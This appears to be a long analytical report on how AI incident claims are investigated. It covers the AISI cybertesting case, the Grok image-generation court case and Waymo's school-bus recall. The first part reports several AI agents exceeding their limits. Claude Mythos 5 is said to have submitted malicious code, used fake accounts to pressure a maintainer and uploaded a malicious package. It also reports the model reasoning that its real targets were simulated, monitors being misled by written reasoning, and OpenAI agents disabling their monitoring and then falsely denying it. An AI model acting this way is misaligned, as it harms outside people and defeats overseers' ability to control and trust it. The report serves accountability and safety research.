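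Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the most serious unsanctioned actions. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

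AISI's own actions helped cause the attack. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. It had also set up the tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI admitted this "pushed" the models towards more transgressive methods. Willison wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". The attack required internet access, but that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 used its access to deceive a stranger.

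### What the log and the written reasoning show

The log of an agent's run contains its commands, their results and the reasoning it wrote in between. The commands show that Mythos 5 created fake accounts. To find out why, investigators first read its written reasoning, where the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It said the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were simulated. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. AISI had been more cautious on 4 August, when Axios' *Safety testers find more examples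 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted it as unsure "to what extent [the model] believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, which again involved Mythos 5, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

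Anthropic tested the reasoning from this run by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each result on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the results as real for only 1% of its actions. It had treated them as simulated for 72% and had not considered whether they were real for the rest. Some gap was reasonable, because the copies had not read the prompt saying there was no internet. But Mythos 5 also assumed the security scanners that installed its package were scripted actors in the exercise, which suggests that it was fitting new evidence to a conclusion it had already reached.

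The written reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In another incident, however, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. An investigator should therefore review the actions both with and without the reasoning.

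### Replaying the attack with the facts corrected

A replay restarts the model from a recorded point, often with one thing changed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI did this. An agent on a long task produces more text than its model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.

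They then added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and others corrected details that Mythos 5 had read as signs of a simulation. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 replays per model. A simulator made up the responses to the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

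The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, so the true rate under those conditions is above 88% with 95% confidence. A replay counts as "continued" if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action.

The researchers also stopped Mythos 5 at the same point and asked it about the maintainer instead of letting it resume. With about four clarifications, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task from the same summary, it attacked. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same mismatch between their answers and their actions. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear mismatch.

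Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident in a similar way. The table shows how often Mythos 5 went on with its attack in both investigations:

| Investigator | Change to the record | Without the change | With the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | 16 clarifications that the target was real and unrelated | 100% | 100% |
| AISI | The same, plus an order not to attack | 100% | 12% |
| Anthropic | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% | About 45% |
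| Anthropic | A line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Anthropic | A reminder of the permitted targets just before the action | 100% | 10% |
| Anthropic | The same reminder three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |

The last two rows may help explain why a plain statement of fact stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays but not in AISI's. Anthropic put the statement in the most recent result, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary, after which the replay could run for up to 50 turns. If the model can disregard a direct instruction after a few turns of its own activity, it can probably disregard a fact too.

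### Belief, recklessness or deceit

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, evidence against that belief should have made it attack less. In Anthropic's replays, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it went ahead with the attack as often as before, which is the best evidence against the simulation explanation. The belief may still have had some effect, since Mythos 5 gave up its original route when told outright that the system was real. Even then, it looked for a simulated target instead in 22% of replays.

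Mythos 5's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported that belief. Honest mistakes would probably have supported the opposite belief in some cases. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep one. It sometimes argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

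AISI calls this motivated reasoning and thinks the motive was probably to complete the task. Anthropic calls it biased reasoning and adds a second fault, recklessness, meaning that the model keeps pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. Around the time it decided to upload the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems, but it uploaded the package anyway.

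Some models that acted recklessly were still willing to abandon their tasks. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the test environment shut down, and it attacked neighbouring systems. Anthropic replayed the run with a new instruction that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. These results suggest that giving agents a working way to stop is a practical remedy.

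Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because its name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Adding evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator reduced it to zero.

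Mythos 5 plainly tried to deceive the maintainer, since it invented people to put pressure on them. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises Anthropic's October finding as severe overreach and dishonesty. It is much less clear that Mythos 5 knew the targets were real and called them simulated to mislead its overseers.

Anthropic found some signs of this in the PyPI run. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question promised that operators would not see them, and in 13% otherwise. When Anthropic asked the model why it was continuing despite a possible harm it had just admitted, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases. Anthropic argues that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of a belief. But a model with no settled view could also produce them, much as Grok gave conflicting reasons for its suspension.

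Anthropic also read Mythos 5's activations with natural language autoencoders. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of those actions the autoencoder's text indicated that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, and the figure would be more informative if compared with the rate from a run that really was simulated. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what the models had done.

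Together, the two investigations support the explanation that Mythos 5 was pursuing its task and interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. They can't rule out that it sometimes knew its stated reasons were false.

### Why a replay can mislead

Replaying an attack from the middle tests whether a model will continue it, which may not explain why the model started. AISI's replays began at a point where the record already contained fake accounts and a plan. Anthropic warns that some of the bad behaviour in such replays may come from the model continuing what is already in the record. The problem is worse when investigators replay the record with a different model, because that model then has to continue another model's attack.

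The simulator can also introduce error. If its responses are implausible, a model may correctly infer that its actions won't hurt anyone, and the replay will then overstate the danger. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results for this reason. In a separate set of simulated challenges, the model wrote in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated.

Suspicion of being tested can also have the opposite effect. If a model realises that the test is about its conduct, it may behave well only for that reason, and the replay will then understate the danger. AISI's separate test used 100 simulated scenarios, each of which tempted the agent to attack an outsider. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports an earlier use of such scenarios. The October results show how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside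 the task:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In September, Anthropic had suggested that changes in training had reduced biased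 reasoning.

A model that says its surroundings are fake may behave just as badly in a real system. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models indicated they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though the work was real. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

The design of the scenario can greatly change the results. Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs in Anthropic's simulated challenges, while 1% of runs in AISI's test reached the final stage of the attack. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke them. Neither figure is an estimate of how often Opus 5 would take such actions in ordinary use.

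Detecting rare behaviour also takes many runs. Mythos 5.1's 0.3% is one run in 300. If that is the true rate, a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour about 72% of the time. Even Opus 5.5's result of no occurrences is compatible with a rate of up to 1%, and the uncertainty is larger than that because AISI ran the same 100 scenarios three times rather than 300 different ones.

A single good outcome can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking it. When Anthropic replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Someone who read only the original log might have thought the model would reliably stop.

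### Looking for a cause in training

OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a particular reward, but Anthropic has found no comparable cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of training episodes early in the model's reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. If training had steadily rewarded the habit, the rate should have risen. More specifically, the model excused bad conduct by claiming that its environment was simulated in about 0.025% of episodes, mostly in faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. AISI suspects that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but it lacks the training records needed to test this.

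OpenAI has been more cautious about explaining one of its own cases. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation.

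That is a better public statement than Anthropic's in July because it offers a possible cause without presenting it as established. The agent's false denial still needs investigating. Deceit is more likely if the record of the change was still in the agent's input when it answered. If a summary had left out that record, the agent may just have produced a plausible answer. OpenAI could also replay the case with a clearer instruction to see whether the agent still disables the monitoring.

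### When the public and the authorities found out

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to its *Incident Report*, and AISI published its account a week later, on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms the publication date. The fuller explanation, which AISI summarised in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), came on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's explanation.

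Anthropic took longer to find all its cases. Its first search covered about 141,000 records but missed some runs that had internet access, including the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic found that incident in August, disclosed it in September and notified the people affected. It then searched about 481 million records, found the same four incidents again and reported no others of similar or worse severity. This is useful evidence that no others exist, but not proof, because a search that catches only half of such incidents on average would still find all four known ones about one time in 16.

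Both organisations are giving METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to their records. Anthropic has also published the record of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning. To repeat the replays, they would also need access to Mythos 5.

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

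A three-month gap can come from slow detection, which better monitoring helps with, or from slow reporting, where it helps to have a deadline that starts when the company discovers the breach. Either way, the authority responsible for the data needs to know promptly which systems the agent entered and what it read or changed. The company can usually get those facts from the log long before anyone can explain why the agent did it.

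## Grok's undressing images: a court weighs a list of safeguards

AISI and Anthropic could rerun the models they were investigating as often as they needed. In March 2026, an Amsterdam judge had to decide whether xAI had fixed Grok, but had little more to go on than the company's list of safeguards and screenshots from the opposing party.

That opponent was Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse. It wanted xAI to stop Grok from producing child sexual abuse material and images that undress real people without their consent. xAI replied that Grok could no longer produce either, which is an exclusion claim. The judgment of 26 March, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026), is largely about whether the evidence supported that claim.

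Offlimits also sued X Corp. and the Irish company that operates X in Europe. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, and that no European court had previously issued a binding injunction against an AI image generator over such content.

### What the companies changed and what they denied

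Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that people on X could use Grok to edit images posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample of the results that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

The companies say xAI strengthened its safeguards against sexualised images of children around 4 January. About five days later, they limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The *Guardian* reported on 16 January that Grok could still make such content from photographs of real women and post it on X. The companies say stricter safeguards for images of real people were in place worldwide by 20 January.

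Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February to demand that they stop, received no answer, and served a summons on 24 February. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok's current image functions permitted either kind of content. They invited Offlimits to a meeting on 9 March.

At the meeting, Offlimits said its tests had still succeeded but gave no details. The companies wrote the same day to ask which account, tool and exact prompts it had used, and for the dates and results. After the meeting, Offlimits tested Grok again and obtained a video of the disputed kind from a photograph of a real person. It sent the companies examples on 11 March, the day before the hearing.

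The judge says the denial and the successful test happened on the same day, but elsewhere in the judgment he or she dates the denial to 6 March. The three-day discrepancy matters little, because the safeguards the companies described were supposed to have been working since January.

### Why the list did not convince the judge

The companies argued that the safeguards of 4 January made it impossible for Grok to fulfil requests for child sexual abuse material, and also that nobody can technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge thought these statements were inconsistent. The second is probably true of any general image generator, and if so, the companies should have claimed that failures were rare and shown how rare.

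They had been a little more careful about images of real people, writing in their letter that the safeguards "restrict" users' ability to make them. That wording is compatible with some failures, but in the same letter they categorically denied that Grok permitted such images.

The list also had a gap. People can reach Grok through X, on its website or in a standalone phone app, and the companies' evidence did not cover all three:

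| Way to reach Grok | Covered by the companies' list | Result when the companies repeated Offlimits' prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside X | Yes | Grok refused |
| Website | Yes | The judgment mentions none |
| Standalone app | Apparently not | The judgment mentions none |

The companies may have forgotten to mention the app. But X has a button for editing images with Grok that sends users to the app or the website, so an unprotected app would have been one click away from any picture on X.

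Restricting image generation to paying users also had limited use. The companies argued that this had ended anonymous image generation through the Grok account on X. Identifying users may deter some of them, but it doesn't stop the model from producing an image. Offlimits wrote that both free and paid Grok accounts could still generate illegal material.

Offlimits' video was the best evidence in the case. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made it without checking for consent, or that this involved processing the person's data. The judge therefore provisionally found that the video breached the GDPR and that Grok could plausibly still make such images. The companies had issued a categorical denial rather than arguing that failures were rare, so one video was enough to refute it.

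The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts inside X and that Grok had refused. The judge said only that this was not enough to remove the doubt. There are good reasons to agree. The judge didn't specify in the judgment whether Offlimits made its video inside X, on the website or in the app, and a refusal in one place doesn't show what happens in another. Chance could also explain the difference, since a prompt that worked one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time. Or xAI could have adjusted a filter after 9 March, and the refusal might show only that it had blocked those particular prompts.

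To tell these explanations apart, the companies would have had to run each prompt many times on the version of Grok in use on 9 March, with the same photograph, type of account and means of access.

The companies told the judge that they had not tested prompts specifying an age under 18, because this is prohibited. The judge found this hard to reconcile with their certainty that Grok could not produce child sexual abuse material. Producing such material can be a crime even in a test, but the companies relied partly on input filters, which a developer can test by sending them text while the image generator is disconnected. That test would show whether the filters catch such requests, but not what the generator would do with any they missed.

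Offlimits' evidence on this part of the claim was weaker than its video. It submitted images of a fictional person whom it considered a minor. The judge could not establish a fictional person's age and left open whether the images were illegal, but accepted that users could test the limits and that the images' legality would depend on context. A company that wants to exclude such material therefore has to define it first, and needs people to judge the borderline results. Without a definition, two testers could count different numbers of failures in the same images.

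### Who had to prove what

Offlimits had to make it plausible that there were justified doubts about the safeguards, but did not have to measure how often they failed. The companies then could not show concretely enough that the safeguards worked. In *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, Golunova (2026), a legal scholar at Maastricht University, describes the outcome as a failure by X and xAI to demonstrate that their measures were effective.

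There is a good case for putting this burden on the developer. xAI knows which filters it runs, can see which requests they block, and can send thousands of test requests through every version of the product. Offlimits could only try prompts from outside, and each successful test created another image of the kind it wanted to prevent.

The main objection is that the companies had to prove a negative. Any system that edits photographs of people will probably fail sometimes, so an opponent who keeps trying will eventually have a screenshot to show the judge. The companies also had only a day before the hearing to examine Offlimits' examples. But they weakened both points by leaving the first letter unanswered for a month and then denying that there was any problem. The judge cited their certainty despite contrary evidence as a reason for attaching a penalty to the order.

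The companies' list recorded updates to the safeguards but included no tests. A more persuasive file would have listed the safeguards in force for each way of reaching Grok, with the date of each change. It would also have reported how many test requests the companies sent, including attempts to get around the safeguards, and how many succeeded. The companies would have needed enough tests in which the safeguards held to support whatever failure rate they claimed, and someone independent should have repeated a sample of the tests.

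The judgment came from preliminary relief proceedings, in which a Dutch judge decides quickly whether a claim is plausible and too urgent to wait for a full trial. It mentions no court-appointed expert like the one in CK's case and no inspection of Grok's filters or logs. A court that examined the filters and logs could still conclude that the safeguards worked better than Offlimits' tests suggested.

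### Whether the user is responsible

The companies' other defence was that the user makes the image and Grok is only a tool. They pointed out that their terms of use forbid such content, and in their letter of 9 March they treated Offlimits' results as a circumvention of the safeguards.

The judge replied that an order to prevent the images doesn't depend on who is liable for them. xAI controls what Grok's image functions can do, so it is the right party to stop them from producing unlawful images. The judge did not decide whether the companies are liable alongside the users. The Munich court went further in GEMA's case, where it held OpenAI responsible for lyrics that simple prompts had produced.

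Circumvention affects how broad an exclusion claim can be, because it is much easier to show that Grok refuses a plain request than that it refuses everyone who tries to trick it. If Offlimits had needed an elaborate trick, the companies could have defended a narrower claim about ordinary use. Offlimits maintained that the material was still easy to generate, and the judge did not assess how much effort its test had taken.

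xAI has since gone after a user itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes* that it sued a South Carolina man in July, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. Such lawsuits may discourage others, but they come after the model has produced the images.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), commenting on the EU's planned ban, makes a more careful version of the companies' argument. It says providers should not be liable for others' misuse if they have appropriate safeguards and their systems don't explicitly facilitate such images. It is particularly concerned about open-source developers. A court applying that rule would still have to decide whether the safeguards were appropriate, so the developer would need much the same evidence that was missing in Amsterdam.

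### The order and its penalty

The judge prohibited xAI from generating or distributing sexual images with functions that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. A second prohibition covers producing, distributing, offering, displaying or possessing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. The Irish company may not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either prohibition. Only the first prohibition applies to X Corp., because the judge had no jurisdiction over images of fictional people distributed outside the country.

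All three companies must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that they have complied, and explain how. The order doesn't specify what the explanation must contain or require anyone to check it. But the judge rejected the companies' earlier explanation as insufficient, so submitting another list of dates and safeguards would be risky.

A company that fails to comply owes Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day, up to €10 million. The penalty and cap apply separately to each of the three companies, so the total could reach €30 million. The judge observed that they would owe nothing if, as they said, they had made the content impossible to generate and distribute.

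This makes the companies bear the consequences if their exclusion claim is wrong. If they were right that nobody can guarantee full compliance, xAI can be certain of avoiding the penalty only by withdrawing the functions that edit or generate pictures of people. If it keeps them, it risks the next test producing a prohibited image.

The order protects only residents of the Netherlands, but Offlimits (2026) argues that it applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. Blocking Dutch users would not be enough, since someone in another country could upload a photograph of a Dutch resident. Offlimits is probably right unless xAI can tell where the person in a photograph lives.

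There seems to be no public report of an appeal or any penalty paid. The safeguards may now work, but perhaps nobody has tested them thoroughly since March.

### Other proceedings over Grok's images

The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining whether X did this properly before and after adding Grok's functions. Vergnolle (2026) still treats the investigation as open in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, written on 3 December.

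Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report described the controls for child sexual abuse material as "managed" and classed the spread of such material as a low risk. The reports can't support claims about Grok because they left it out entirely, whereas the list in Amsterdam seemed to omit only the app. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't choose which integrated services to assess.

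The Labour MP Jess Asato is suing xAI in the High Court in London. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok makes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether a developer is liable for sexualised images that its users generate, a question the Amsterdam judge did not decide. By late July, Asato was asking the court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

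An order to install safeguards is easier to check than an order to prevent every prohibited image, but an installed safeguard can still fail. "Permanent" safeguards would also need retesting after each update, because a change to the model can weaken a filter that worked before.

xAI is also challenging a ban on AI-generated fake nude images in Minnesota, the first of its kind in the United States. A federal judge left the ban in force in September while the case continues, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

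### The EU ban on undressing tools

The amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

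The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from placing systems built for this purpose on the market. A general system such as Grok falls under the ban only if it meets two conditions. The prohibited output must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

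Under this test, the companies' attempt to repeat Offlimits' prompts would have mattered more. A single video shows that Grok could produce the content, but a regulator who has to show that the outcome is reproducible would want to obtain it again and record the prompt, version and number of attempts.

The provider can also admit some failures and argue that its safeguards are adequate, a defence the companies gave up in Amsterdam by denying any problem. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its rules, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, take account of foreseeable ways around them, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The provider therefore needs evidence that failures are rare enough, but the recitals don't give a number. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to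 Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The recitals also say the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies with it, where national law provides a defence for such work. This weakens the companies' excuse that they could not run these tests, though a developer would still have to check the criminal law of each country before testing for child sexual abuse material.

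The EU ban is narrower than the Amsterdam order on partial nudity. The Dutch order applies to sexual images that undress someone even partly. The EU ban covers partly nude pictures only if they show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so many edits that put people in revealing clothing would fall outside it.

Enforcement has barely begun. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament think Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lack a proper enforcement framework. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading on their platforms. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible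 in the EU on 3 December. Those sites should be easier to act against, because a regulator who can show that a site is meant for undressing images doesn't have to assess its safeguards.

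## Waymo and stopped school buses: a software update as proof of a fix

Offlimits could test xAI's claim only by getting Grok to make more of the images it objected to. The public school district in Austin, Texas, had an easier way to check a similar claim from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. Cameras on the district's buses record vehicles that pass illegally while children get on or off, and in 2025 they recorded some of Waymo's vehicles doing so.

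Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. They must also stay stopped until the signals end, which Waymo's cars failed to do.

The case began in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo with no safety operator on board stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway and its car could not see the lights or the sign, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an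 investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

The Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to review its own bus video. Its drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the district had installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, and they recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025. In one, a car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted by Government Technology.

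### How the fault arose

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

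The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and traced the increase to this fault. On 30 October a safety committee decided to issue a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

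This explanation identifies a specific change and a mechanism, but it covers only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations remain unexplained. Some of those may have happened before the August release reached most of the cars.

### What a recall report must contain

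In a recall, the manufacturer must report a safety defect to NHTSA and remedy it by repair, replacement or refund. A software update can count as a repair, so a recall doesn't necessarily take vehicles off the road. NHTSA confirmed in 2016 that its enforcement powers cover fully self-driving vehicles. Waymo filed its recall on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 driving systems, three weeks after it finished updating them. It owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify.

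The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) lists what the report must contain. A manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles, explain how they differ from those it isn't recalling, and estimate what share has the defect. It must describe the defect and the safety risk, give a dated chronology of the events that led it to diagnose a safety defect, and describe its programme for remedying the problem. NHTSA's form also has a field for the cause. Waymo left that field blank and explained the cause in its description of the defect.

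As an update record, Waymo's filing is better than most. It gives the affected software versions, the reason for the change and the dates of installation. But the regulation doesn't require a filing to include evidence that the remedy works. Manufacturers that run a notification campaign must file quarterly reports on how many vehicles they have repaired, but these don't measure whether the remedy solved the problem. Waymo wrote that it had installed the hotfix after "successful validation", but didn't describe the tests or their results.

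NHTSA had already asked Waymo for much more in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency told Waymo to list every relevant software change since March 2020, with the date, the reason and the versions before and after. For each incident, it wanted the software version, video and a brief explanation of the system's decision-making. It also asked for renderings of the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. An investigator could use these to check whether a car had wrongly predicted that the bus was about to move, without relying on Waymo's summary.

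### What the bus cameras could test

The district could check Waymo's claim without seeing any of its software. If the hotfix worked, the cameras should stop recording Waymo cars passing buses. The counts below combine FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*:

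| Period | Software on the cars | Violations recorded in Austin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | Faulty release, on most cars from mid-September | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Hotfix being installed | 5 |
| 18 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Hotfix on all affected cars | 5 |

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the district, saying it had made "certain software updates". The district took the next five violations as proof that the updates were not working. But Waymo didn't finish installing them until 17 November, so some or all of those cars may still have had the old software. Waymo could settle this by matching each car in the videos with the date of its update.

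A violation on 1 December was harder to dismiss, because every affected car had the hotfix by then. The district's police chief said it showed that the changes had not resolved the issue, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. One video of a violation was enough to refute any claim that Waymo's cars no longer passed stopped school buses.

These counts can't show whether the hotfix made violations rarer. The district recorded 14 violations in the 11 weeks before the hotfix, or about 1.3 a week. Excluding three weeks for holidays, a little over five school weeks passed between the hotfix and mid-January. At the old rate, the cameras would have recorded six or seven violations in that time, but the count would be five or fewer about one time in three by chance alone. Waymo was also expanding in Austin, so its cars may have been meeting more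 buses.

The cameras record only the failures, so calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped bus and behaved correctly. Waymo is best placed to count those, and in its letter NHTSA asked for the number for each car.

### A violation with a different cause

The cameras also can't show why a car drove on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce its recommendations, examined a violation that occurred on 12 January 2026. Its preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

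The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

On this account, the car behaved as the hotfix intended until it received the wrong answer from remote staff. Waymo's description of its fix could therefore be entirely accurate even if its cars still passed stopped school buses. A claim to have ruled out the fault would cover only the driving software, while a claim to have ruled out the behaviour would also have to cover the remote staff, the wording of their prompts and how the car uses their answers.

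Investigators needed the bus video to establish that the car had broken the law after the hotfix, and the remote assistance exchange to establish how it happened. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Waymo's safety evidence

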